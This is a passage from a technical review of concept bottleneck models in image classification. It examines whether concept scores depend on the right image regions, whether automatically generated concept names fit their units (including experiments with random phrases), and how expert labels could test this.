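Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that the standard training of a concept bottleneck model doesn't tie a concept to an area of the image. On CUB, inferring a concept from the species can even lower the training loss, because the species-level labels count a tanager whose wings are hidden behind a leaf as having black wings. On that photograph, a model that answers 0.5 because the wings aren't visible has a concept loss of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for a model that infers black wings from the species and answers 0.95.

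Accurate labels don't remove the problem if concepts tend to occur together. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how well a model can predict one concept purely from others. Take *s* facts about other concepts, such as "the tail is black" or "the belly is not white". Each fact holds in at least a share β of the images, and when it holds, it gives the value of the target concept with an error rate of at most α. Then some predictor that uses only these facts has an error rate of at most

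$$\varepsilon \leq \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With ten facts, β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so a "black wings" unit could be right 92% of the time with the wings cut out of every picture. The second term is the chance that none of the facts holds, assuming they are independent. If all ten held in the same photographs, they would cover only 30% of all the photographs. The bound shows only that such a predictor exists, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one.

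### Saliency maps of wings and legs

A saliency map marks the pixels on which a score depends. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made such maps for the concept scores of joint and independent bottleneck models on CUB. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ and moves in small steps to the photograph $x$. For the score $g_j$ of concept *j*, pixel value *i* gets

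$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

These values add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. If the baseline is entirely black, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so black wings can't show up on the map. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for their wing maps.

The saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". All the photographs came from the training set, and both models had predicted the concepts in them correctly. Independent training didn't help, although it prevents the class loss from affecting the concept scores. The species-level labels are a more likely cause than the class loss, since both models learned from them.

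This evidence is a few pictures, with no measure of how well the maps overlap with the parts. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. A map that covers the whole bird may not show a fault in the network, which might need the outline of the body to find the wing.

A map can also overstate how much a score depends on the right part of the image. Suppose the "black wings" score is the larger of two signals, 0.9 from the wing and 0.8 from the beak, and both grow in proportion as the input changes from the baseline to the photograph. Integrated Gradients then assigns the whole score to the wing, but covering the wing lowers the score only to 0.8, the signal from the beak.

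Without using saliency maps, Margeloiu and colleagues trained single-concept bottleneck models on knee X-rays and compared them with a predictor that received the radiologists' value for the same concept. Depending on the concept, the jointly trained models predicted the arthritis grade with an RMSE of 0.44 to 0.50, while the predictor given the true value had an RMSE of 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained models' concept scores must therefore have contained extra information about the grade from the X-ray. Some of it may be a finer grading of the same sign, but much of it probably came from other parts of the knee.

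### Covering parts of the picture

Raman and colleagues tested locality more directly by covering part of an image and measuring how much each concept score changed. A local score should change a lot when the part that shows its concept is covered, and hardly at all when an unrelated part is covered.

CUB records the centre of each body part. The researchers blacked out all pixels within 0.3 image widths of a part's centre, except those closer to the centre of another part. They also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with ten kinds of object as concepts and a box around each object. The third dataset contained artificial pictures with either a triangle or a square at each position, chosen independently of the other positions.

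The table gives the average change in a concept score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The CEM represents concepts with vectors, and the ProbCBM represents them with distributions over vectors.

| Images | Model | Own part covered | Unrelated part covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
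| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Shapes | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On CUB, it made almost no difference which part was covered. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail was fully covered. The average changes are small partly because most concepts are absent from most birds, and a score near 0 tends to stay there. Raman and colleagues therefore also tested just the tail concepts that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence, enlarging the covered area step by step. Even large masks didn't change these predictions much. The model could also mistake a black disc for black plumage, but filling the covered area with average pixel values instead gave the same pattern.

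The standard CBM's concept scores depended somewhat more on the right part of the image in COCO, where the labels record what is in each picture. But covering an unrelated object still had two thirds of the effect of covering the right one, perhaps because objects such as bowls and spoons often appear together.

Raman and colleagues recommend designs with richer representations, such as the CEM and ProbCBM, but the table gives little support for this. On CUB and COCO, these models' scores change less than the standard CBM's when something unrelated disappears, but also when the concept itself disappears. On the shapes, removing an unrelated shape changes the CEM's scores far more than the standard CBM's, and almost as much as removing the right shape does. ProbCBM on COCO has the best ratio of any model on photographs. Its scores change three times as much when the concept disappears as when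 something unrelated does, though both changes are tiny.

The standard CBM behaved almost ideally on the artificial shapes. A perfectly local model would have values of 0.5 and 0, because it can only guess what a covered shape was. But Raman and colleagues also ran a much harsher test, in which an algorithm altered everything outside a shape's own region to move the score as much as possible. In that test, the same model's score moved across the full range from 0 to 1.

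They repeated the harsh test on networks with three to seven layers, all with perfect concept accuracy. The average change was at least 0.4 and tended to grow with depth, even when they kept the number of weights constant. Cameras don't produce images like these, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, but it does show that perfect accuracy and independent concepts don't guarantee locality.

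### Changing the labels and the data

If the labels and the correlations are to blame, better data should produce local concepts without any change to the model. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "Four of Clubs", and the class was the type of poker hand. They made three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images:

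- random cards, drawn from the full deck of 52
- poker cards, drawn so that each type of hand was about equally common
- class-level cards, in which every type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, from a set of 11.

In all three versions, a card counted as present only if it was visible. The class-level version therefore has correlations like those in CUB's species-level labels, but not their errors.

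Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. They measured what share of the positive relevance fell on the correct card. A method that ignored the concept would put about a third of the relevance on each card.

With random cards and poker cards, the share was between 70% and 80% for most concepts. With class-level cards, the share was low for most concepts, although concept accuracy was slightly higher (99.99%, compared with 99.93% for random cards). For example, the Two and Four of Hearts appeared only together, so a network could use either card to predict both. The Four of Clubs appeared in two different hands, and its relevance fell on the right card.

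This is good evidence that correlations alone can destroy locality, and that varied combinations can restore it. However, a high share for one concept is little evidence of locality if the relevance for other concepts falls in the same place. The Five of Clubs also had a high share in the class-level version, but the relevance for the other two cards in its hand fell on that card too.

The results for real images were weaker. Furby and colleagues trained models on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, with 13 findings as concepts, and compared the maps with radiologists' outlines. Even for the best concept, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. Models trained with labels for each X-ray did better on some findings, and models trained with class-level labels on others, such as "lung opacity". The class-level models highlighted nearly the same area for every finding,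 which favours findings that happen to lie in that area. A program had extracted the training labels from written reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present, so these labels were far less accurate than those for the cards.

Raman and colleagues also found that varied training data helps. They trained models on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in a dataset. The more combinations a model had seen, the less its scores differed between images with the same true concept value. This measure also counts ordinary prediction errors, so it supports the playing-card result only indirectly.

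### After self-attention has mixed the patches

In a vision transformer, self-attention mixes information between patches, so a heat map over patch positions shows where a signal ended up, which may not be where it came from. Better labels may not remove this additional difficulty.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, encountered this problem with their method, language-anchored decomposition, which explains a trained classifier without retraining it. A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class. The method then makes copies of a photograph, each with a small red circle in a different position, and CLIP compares each copy with each concept. CLIP tends to respond to what is inside the circle, so the similarity scores form a rough map of where each concept appears in the photograph.

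These similarities go into a matrix *S*, with a row for each position and a column for each concept. If *A* contains the classifier's embeddings at the same positions, the method looks for non-negative directions *W* such that

$$A \approx S W^\top$$

Each column of *W* is then the direction for one named concept. For a new photograph, the method keeps *W* fixed and calculates how much of each direction to use at every position. These amounts form the heat maps.

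On a convolutional ResNet-34, the map for the concept "maple neck" highlighted the neck of an electric guitar in one photograph after another. Removing the most important concepts damaged the classifier's predictions, with a deletion score of 0.90 (higher means more damage). On a vision transformer, the deletion score was 0.02 and the maps were diffuse. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, although the map for "yellow peel" did highlight the banana. Akash and colleagues describe these maps as closer to general saliency or edge detection than to evidence for parts.

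The deletion score of 0.02 is weak evidence about location because the transformer computes the class from its CLS token, which had already gathered information from the patches before the method removed any concepts. Akash and colleagues therefore warn against comparing this score with those of convolutional networks. For the same reason, it is not impressive that the classifier kept 98% of its predictions when the method rebuilt the patch embeddings from concepts.

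The diffuse maps are more informative, but the method may have contributed to them. Its concept strengths and directions are all non-negative, so their sums can't reproduce the negative numbers in a transformer's embeddings. Some of the phrases also describe things that can't be seen in an image, such as "cold blooded", whose map highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Maps can be wrong on convolutional networks too. For skin lesions, the method mostly highlighted the border and the surrounding skin instead of the interior, which dermatologists rely on most.

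*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to outline each concept, computes a concept direction from the outlined regions, and then maps where that direction appears in a new image. The paper restricts these maps to convolutional networks because vision transformers "lack inherent spatial correspondence", and leaves localised explanations for transformers as an open problem. It states this limit without demonstrating it experimentally. For transformers, the method still computes concept directions by averaging the patch embeddings inside an outline at a middle layer, which assumes that those embeddings retain some local information.

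Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that transformers carry reliable concept signals, but only in a few patches. They scored each patch by taking the dot product of its embedding with a concept's direction. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. Most patches of a car, for instance, may score no higher for "car" than the background does.

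With a threshold that kept only the few highest patch scores, Goldberg and colleagues detected concepts in COCO images with an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.67 when they averaged over all patches and 0.57 when they used the CLS token. Detection got worse when they included more than the top 5 to 10% of the patches showing the concept.

They explain this with a simplified attention head that looks for a single concept. If $s_i$ is the concept score of patch *i*, the head updates it to

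$$s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(\gamma s_i s_j)$$

where λ and γ are positive constants. A patch with a high score attends mostly to other high-scoring patches, so its score grows faster. Take 100 patches, one with a score of 2, one with 1 and 98 with 0, and set λ = 1 and γ = 2. After one update, the scores are 3.92, 1.73 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 2.19, while the gap between the second patch and the rest has grown from 1 to 1.70. After many layers, the strong patches become similar again relative to their size, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real transformers aren't deep enough for this to take over.

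If this holds for the concept scores of trained bottleneck models, we shouldn't expect a heat map to fill in the whole wing, and averaging over all patches, as the Concept Transformer does, would dilute the best evidence. However, the F1 scores measure whether a concept is somewhere in the image, not whether the strongest patch lies on it. Goldberg and colleagues report that heat maps computed from the strongest patches match human outlines better than those computed from the concept's general direction. ConceptAttention and GRACE also located objects fairly well from transformer features, so mixing doesn't completely erase location.

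### Building location into the model

The Concept Transformer trains its attention on the recorded locations of parts. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) gets locations without human labels. The training targets for its spatially aware bottleneck model, SALF-CBM, come from the same red circles and CLIP comparisons. Most bottleneck models average the encoder's features over the image before computing concept scores. SALF-CBM instead keeps the features in a grid, and for a vision transformer it arranges the patch embeddings back into one. It applies the same linear layer at each position to get a map for every concept, then pools each map into a single score. A sparse linear layer computes the class from these scores.

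The model therefore uses the map to predict the class, and a user can raise or lower a concept in one region and see how the prediction changes. Benou and Riklin Raviv report higher accuracy than bottleneck models without maps on several classification tasks, and sometimes higher accuracy than the original network. They also report that the heat maps outlined image content better than widely used saliency methods did.

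Neither result shows that a concept score depends on the right part of the image. A heat map can match an outline even if the score at each position depends on pixels elsewhere, because the encoder has already combined information from a large area. The targets aren't purely local either, because CLIP receives the whole photograph even when only one part is circled. It may give a circled branch a fairly high score for "black wings" if a Scarlet Tanager is sitting on it.

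The training loss doesn't correct this. It applies Label-free CBM's cubed cosine similarity to each position separately, comparing the model's outputs with CLIP's scores across photographs. Suppose there are two photographs. In the first, CLIP's score for "black wings" is 0.30 at the wing and 0.28 at the branch. In the second, which has no black wings, it is 0.20 at the same two positions. A model that outputs 1 everywhere in the first photograph and 0 everywhere in the second matches the targets perfectly, although its maps are flat. With thousands of photographs and birds in different places, flat maps would match less well, but the loss still never compares the wing with the branch in the same photograph.

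### A test for a given model

To find out what a particular "black wings" score depends on, a researcher can vary the wings and the rest of the bird separately. Male Scarlet and Summer Tanagers suit this well, since the researcher can swap the wings between photographs of the two species in similar poses. The result might look like this:

| | Rest of a Scarlet Tanager | Rest of a Summer Tanager |
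| --- | --- | --- |
| Black wings | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Red wings | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Changing the wings moves the score by 0.35 on one bird and 0.65 on the other, or 0.50 on average. Changing the rest of the bird moves it by 0.25 and 0.55, or 0.40 on average, so the score depends on the rest of the bird almost as much as on the wings. The two averages would be close to 1 and 0 if the score were perfectly local, and close to 0 and 1 if it were based only on the species, as identified from the rest of the bird.

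The researcher needs many such pairs, made from photographs the model wasn't trained on. Swapping the wings of two Scarlet Tanagers is a control, because any change in the score must come from the seams or from small differences between the wings. The test works for both convolutional networks and transformers because it uses only the image and the final score. If the model also produces a heat map, the researcher can use the same pairs to check whether the map changes at the wings when the wings change.

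The swap also shows whether a network uses the rest of the bird only to find the wing, which saliency maps can't show. The two species have much the same shape, so the swap preserves the outline that the network may need to find the wing. If the score still changes with the rest of the bird, the need to find the wing can't explain the change.

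## Do automatically supplied concept names fit?

Task accuracy can't show whether a name belongs to its unit, because swapping the names of two units in a trained bottleneck model, such as "red body" and "black wings", changes none of the model's scores or predictions. If people have labelled the concepts, concept accuracy gives at least some evidence. But models that get their concepts from a language model and their scores from CLIP usually have no human labels to compare with, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* notes that most work on them is chiefly concerned with task accuracy.

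Several groups have replaced the concept names with nonsense, and accuracy often hardly fell. This counts against the defense that the names matter at an earlier stage, when the model computes the score for "black wings" by comparing the photograph with those words. If the names mattered there, nonsense should make the scores useless and lower the accuracy.

### Two linear layers in a row

The reason is the algebra that came up with LaBo's 5,000 phrases: two linear layers in a row collapse into one. With an embedding *z* of *d* numbers, a matrix *E* of *k* concept vectors and a linear final predictor with weights *W*, the class scores are, apart from constants,

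$$s = W(Ez) = (WE)z$$

The bottleneck model exactly reproduces an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding, with weights *V*, if *WE* = *V*. Such a *W* exists for any *V* when *d* of the concept vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), whatever the concepts are named. In that case there is a matrix $E^+$ with $E^+E = I$, and setting $W = VE^+$ gives *WE* = *V*.

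The two-number embedding from the beginning shows how it works. A Scarlet Tanager had the embedding (0.9, 0.8). The weights were (1, 2) for Scarlet and (1, −2) for Summer, with a constant of 1 for Summer, which gave scores of 2.5 and 0.3. Replace "red body" and "black wings" with two terms from Roman law, "emperors" with the vector (1, 1) and "magistrate" with the vector (1, −1):

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = VE^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

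The photograph now scores 1.7 for "emperors" and 0.1 for "magistrate". Scarlet gets 1.5 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5, and Summer gets −0.5 × 1.7 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 1 = 0.3, the same scores as before. The model's explanation would be that the bird is a Scarlet Tanager because of "emperors".

Tapli and colleagues (CVPR 2026) call this the *linearity problem* and write that such models bypass the concept layer. I would put it less strongly. Vectors that do measure redness and wing colour collapse into the same classifier, so the algebra shows only that accuracy would be the same whether or not the names are right.

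With fewer concepts than embedding dimensions, the match is only approximate. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound for concept vectors drawn at random. If a class score has the weights *w*, the average squared error of the best approximation is

$$\text{error}(k) \leq \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and zero for *k* ≥ *d*. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. For an embedding of 512 numbers, 128 random concepts lower the bound by a quarter and 384 lower it by three quarters.

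Accuracy can recover much sooner than that, because an error in the class scores matters only if it changes which class comes first. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that embeddings tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. If they lie in a flat subspace of *m* dimensions, *m* random concepts are enough to recover them exactly.

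### Random words in place of concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues froze a layer of random vectors on top of CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder and trained only the final predictor on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose with the number of vectors and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, which use meaningful concepts, were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random vectors.

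Tapli and colleagues used text instead. One of their concept sets contained 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "yeoxs", and another contained words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. On the 100-class portion of ImageNet, a linear bottleneck model scored above 85% with either set. The random strings outnumber the 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 embedding, so we would expect roughly this result from the algebra.

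Fewer phrases can be enough when the task is easy. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) made up random phrases of one to five dictionary words and scored them with a CLIP encoder whose embedding has 512 numbers. On CIFAR-10, 64 phrases gave 89.8% accuracy, compared with about 94.6% for a linear classifier on the embedding.

The choice of phrases affects accuracy more on some datasets than on others. With 400 phrases for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small everyday photographs, random phrases gave 68.8% accuracy and LaBo's chosen phrases 69.9%. On CUB, also with 400 phrases, the figures were 52.2% and 65.1%. So when phrases are scarce and the classes are hard to tell apart, accuracy gives some evidence about the concept set as a whole, but it can't show that a particular phrase fits its score.

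### A non-linear layer and its limits

To remedy this, Tapli and colleagues compute the concept scores with two layers and a ReLU between them, instead of one linear layer. Accuracy then depended on the concept names. On the 100 ImageNet classes, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points, but hardly changed the linear model's accuracy.

The remedy lowers accuracy somewhat, even with good concepts. The linear model scored 88.0% and the non-linear one 82.3%. When Tapli and colleagues also trained the non-linear model to imitate an unrestricted classifier, it scored about 85.5%, but they say that models trained by imitation need further checks for leakage.

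A drop of 25 points from 85.5% also leaves about 60%, on a task where guessing would give 1%. Nonsense still works fairly well, and the algebra suggests why. The new concept scores are $A_2\,\text{ReLU}(A_1 z)$, so the class scores are

$$s = W A_2\,\text{ReLU}(A_1 z)$$

The matrices *W* and $A_2$ are still adjacent, so they can be multiplied into one. With enough independent concepts, the model can reproduce any linear classifier on the hidden units, whatever the concepts are called. But training now shapes the hidden units to predict the concept scores, so they may lose information about the image that isn't useful for predicting those scores. Hidden units trained with random strings as concepts presumably keep less useful information than those trained with relevant phrases.

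### Judging a concept set before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to recognise an unsuitable concept set without training a classifier. They score an image against every concept with a vision-language model, rescale the scores, keep the 100 highest, and convert these into shares $p_j$ with softmax. They then compute the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

*H* is 4.61 if all 100 concepts respond equally and lower if only a few stand out. Tapli and colleagues take a lower *H* as a sign that the concepts suit the images. The table shows averages over images for two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP.

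| Scoring model and dataset | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAIL, ImageNet (100 classes) | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| SAIL, CUB | 4.31 | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| SAIL, Places365 | 3.08 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| CLIP, ImageNet (100 classes) | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| CLIP, CUB | 4.46 | 4.42 | 4.54 |
| CLIP, Places365 | 4.48 | 4.47 | 4.56 |

With SAIL, the measure works well. An entropy of 3.66 corresponds to 39 equally strong concepts, and 4.50 to 90. With CLIP, which most bottleneck models of this kind use, the measure doesn't distinguish at all between relevant concepts and ones from Roman law, and on CUB it rates the Roman law concepts above the attributes that people wrote for birds. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe the separation as clear across all models and datasets.

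In another test, they mixed random strings into the CUB attributes, so that a quarter of the set was random, and removed concepts to lower the entropy. Only 17.9% of the removed concepts were random strings, although blind removal should give about 25%. (They report 13.7% for blind removal, which is hard to square with the mixture.)

Even where it works, the measure doesn't show whether a concept responds to the right thing. If CLIP gave "black wings" a high score for every bird in front of a dark background, the entropy could be just as low.

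### Fewer concepts for each decision

Random concepts work because there are many of them, so another remedy is to limit how many the model may use. Srivastava and colleagues propose the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of concepts used to predict a class, and suggest comparing models at the same NEC. They report that, at an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM beats earlier methods in accuracy by 4.27% to 51.09% on five benchmarks.

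Wang and Paschke's experiments give some idea of how such a limit affects random names. They trained an ordinary bottleneck model on CIFAR-10 with 60 random phrases and increased the sparsity penalty on its final predictor. Accuracy fell from 84.5% at a strength of 0.1 to 70.0% at 0.5 and 37.3% at 0.8. In a separate experiment, Post-hoc CBM with concepts from ConceptNet still scored 85.9% at a strength of 0.8, using five concepts per class. The two penalties mixed absolute values and squares in slightly different proportions, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the gap of almost 50 points suggests that accuracy can be used to distinguish meaningful phrases from random ones when each decision uses few concepts.

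Wang and Paschke propose splitting the decision into a hierarchy. Their Concept Flow Model groups similar classes into a tree by clustering their average CLIP embeddings. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts and uses them to divide a probability of 1 among its branches. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned constant. If the root gives "songbirds" 0.9 and the next branching point gives Scarlet Tanager 0.8, the product is 0.72. Concepts about vehicles can't affect the choice between two songbirds, because they belong to a different part of the tree.

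With random phrases on CIFAR-10, a tree with four branching points was much less accurate than a flat model:

| Random phrases in total | Flat model | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 32 | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 128 | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

The tree has to divide the phrases among its branching points. It was about as accurate as the flat model when it had four times as many phrases, as Wang and Paschke's theory predicts. Random phrases can therefore still be useful in a hierarchy, but it needs more of them.

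With 60 meaningful phrases, the tree scored 91.6% on CIFAR-10, 15 points more than with random ones. For LaBo, which is flat, the difference was less than two points. Wang and Paschke conclude that the tree relies more on what the phrases mean. But part of the difference probably comes from how the phrases were chosen. They used a statistical procedure to select meaningful phrases whose scores separate the training classes, while the random phrases seem to have come straight from a pool. When they drew phrases at random from the meaningful candidates, the tree scored 81.3%. So about five points of the gain came from using phrases about the right subject and about ten from the selection. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the subject mattered more than the selection. Random phrases gave 72.8%, randomly drawn meaningful ones 81.8%, and selected ones 85.4%.

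A hierarchy also doesn't ensure that a concept name is true of the photograph. Wang and Paschke show a flat model using "vehicle body paint" to recognise a cat, a mistake the tree prevents. But the tree wrongly detected "orange streaks" on a Belted Kingfisher that has none. For a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, one of the tree's most active concepts was "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean".

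### An object detector as annotator

VLG-CBM is designed to produce better concept labels as well as fewer concepts. A language model lists visual features for each class, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, looks for them in the training photographs. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. Concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music", are dropped. The concept layer learns from these yes-or-no labels and from images cropped to a single box, each labeled with only that box's concept.

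This ties "black wings" to a region of the photograph, which a CLIP score for the whole image doesn't do. But Srivastava and colleagues use the detector to look only for the concepts listed for each photograph's own class, a weakness they don't discuss where they describe the procedure. If the language model listed "perching" for the Summer Tanager and not for the Scarlet Tanager, every perching Scarlet Tanager would be labelled as not perching. The concept labels would then contain information about the class, much like CUB's species-level labels, and a model could do well at an NEC of 5 partly for that reason.

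### Scores against expert labels

The most direct way to check the names is to compare the scores with human labels that the model wasn't trained on. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* does this on three datasets. Shapes3d has rendered objects with 42 concepts, and the task is to predict whether an image shows a red pill. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as hair colour, and the task is to predict the recorded gender. The third is CUB, with the usual 112 concepts. All the models used each dataset's own concept list, so a poor result can't be due to badly chosen phrases.

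| Model | Shapes3d, class | Shapes3d, concepts | CelebA, class | CelebA, concepts | CUB, class | CUB, concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The class columns give F1 scores. The paper describes the concept columns as the area under the ROC curve, but random guessing would score 0.5 on that measure, and 0.25 would mean that images without the concept usually scored higher than images with it. The values may instead come from a precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about as high as the concept's frequency in the data. Comparisons between models on the same dataset are safer to rely on than the absolute values.

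Automatic names did badly in that comparison. On CUB, Label-free CBM classified birds practically as well as the model trained on human labels (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept scores were far worse. On CelebA it was the best classifier, but its concept scores were again much worse than the human-labelled model's. VLG-CBM's detector labels helped a great deal on CUB, but on the other two datasets its concept scores were the worst in the table.

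LaBo scored only 0.27 on CUB, though it had reported an accuracy of 81% with its own, much longer list of phrases. The paper attributes most of the poor result to an encoder that had no special training on birds, but also suggests that a longer list retains more information about the class even if the concepts mean nothing.

The vision-language models' labels were often wrong. On CelebA, the best labeller was LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images. About 69% of the concepts it marked as present were also present in the human labels, and it found 67% of the concepts that the human labels marked as present. On Shapes3d, CLIP scored only about 30% on both measures. The colours and shapes in Shapes3d are simple, but its rendered scenes look unlike most of the photographs these models learned from.

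Grounding DINO did far better on CUB, with 97% and 90%. If it was prompted only with attributes of the bird's own species, as in VLG-CBM's usual procedure, and then compared with species-level labels, the first figure would almost automatically be high. The bird result may therefore overstate the detector's accuracy. But all of these labellers are small or old by 2026 standards, and the paper predicts that larger models will label better. Its figures show that a model can be accurate even when its concept names fit badly, but they don't set a limit on how good automatic names can become.

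### Replacing the learned predictor with the true rule

A learned final predictor can compensate for wrong concept scores. If the "black wings" score is always high for red wings and low for black ones, the predictor gives it a negative weight for Scarlet Tanager. A fixed rule based on the meaning of the names can't adapt like this. Schmalwasser and colleagues used such a rule on Elements, a set of artificial images in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to pick the right combination, such as "red striped square", from 36.

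| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned predictor | Class accuracy, true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

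The learned predictor was nearly perfect in every row, while the true rule's accuracy ranged from perfect to barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, despite its concept accuracy of 85%. Each object lacks most of the concepts, so a model can be right most of the time by answering "absent". The detector was trained on natural photographs, while Elements shows geometric shapes on a white background, so this result doesn't carry over to birds.

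The second row concerns methods such as Post-hoc CBM, which can learn a concept from another dataset. The concept detectors' average accuracy fell from 98% on images like those used for training to 77% on the new ones. Developers can be warned of this drop without concept labels for the new images. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish embeddings of the two sets of images, and its success correlated above 0.9 with the concept detectors' errors.

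The row with random flips shows that wrong labels aren't always harmful. For a linear concept layer, what matters is whether the error in the labels, δ(*x*), goes along with the embedding *z*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x)\, z\big] = 0$$

If this average is zero, the concept layer learns the same thing as it would from correct labels, given enough data. The average is close to zero when labels are flipped for reasons unrelated to the image. It is not when a model marks "boat" wherever there is water, because the model's errors then correlate with what the embedding records about water, and the "boat" unit learns to detect water too.

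Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking automatic labellers by the correlation between their errors and the embeddings. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so this ranking favours Grounding DINO. But Grounding DINO scored only 4% with the true rule. The correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are, so it is a poor guide on its own.

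### A comparison that would settle it

In tests with random phrases as concept names, the ReLU layer, the sparsity penalty and the hierarchy each made the nonsense less effective. None of those tests checked whether individual names fit, but a modest number of expert labels would do that. Labelling a hundred photographs for each of 112 concepts would take 11,200 judgements, compared with the 3.7 million in CUB, and would measure an accuracy of 80% on a single concept to within about 8 points. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* suggests asking people for labels where the automatic ones are poor, which would improve the concept layer as well as test it.

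A convincing comparison would use the same encoder, pool size, selection procedure and limit on concepts per class for meaningful phrases and random strings. Accuracy with a learned predictor would then show whether the meaningful phrases help. Replacing that predictor with field-guide rules, such as "a bird with a red body and black wings is a Scarlet Tanager", would test whether the scores match their names, because swapping two names would then change the predictions. A model could still pass this test by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes. The expert labels should therefore describe individual photographs and include birds that differ within a species. For example, a "red body" score that fits its name must distinguish red male Scarlet Tanagers from yellowish females.

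## Can people correct and use the concepts?

In an *intervention*, a person replaces a predicted concept score and the model recomputes the class. If a "black wings" score means what its name suggests, someone who can't tell a Scarlet Tanager from a Summer Tanager can still help the classifier by looking at the wings and correcting the score. Koh and colleagues expected interventions to be most useful in high-stakes fields such as medicine, and wherever concepts are easier to recognise than classes.

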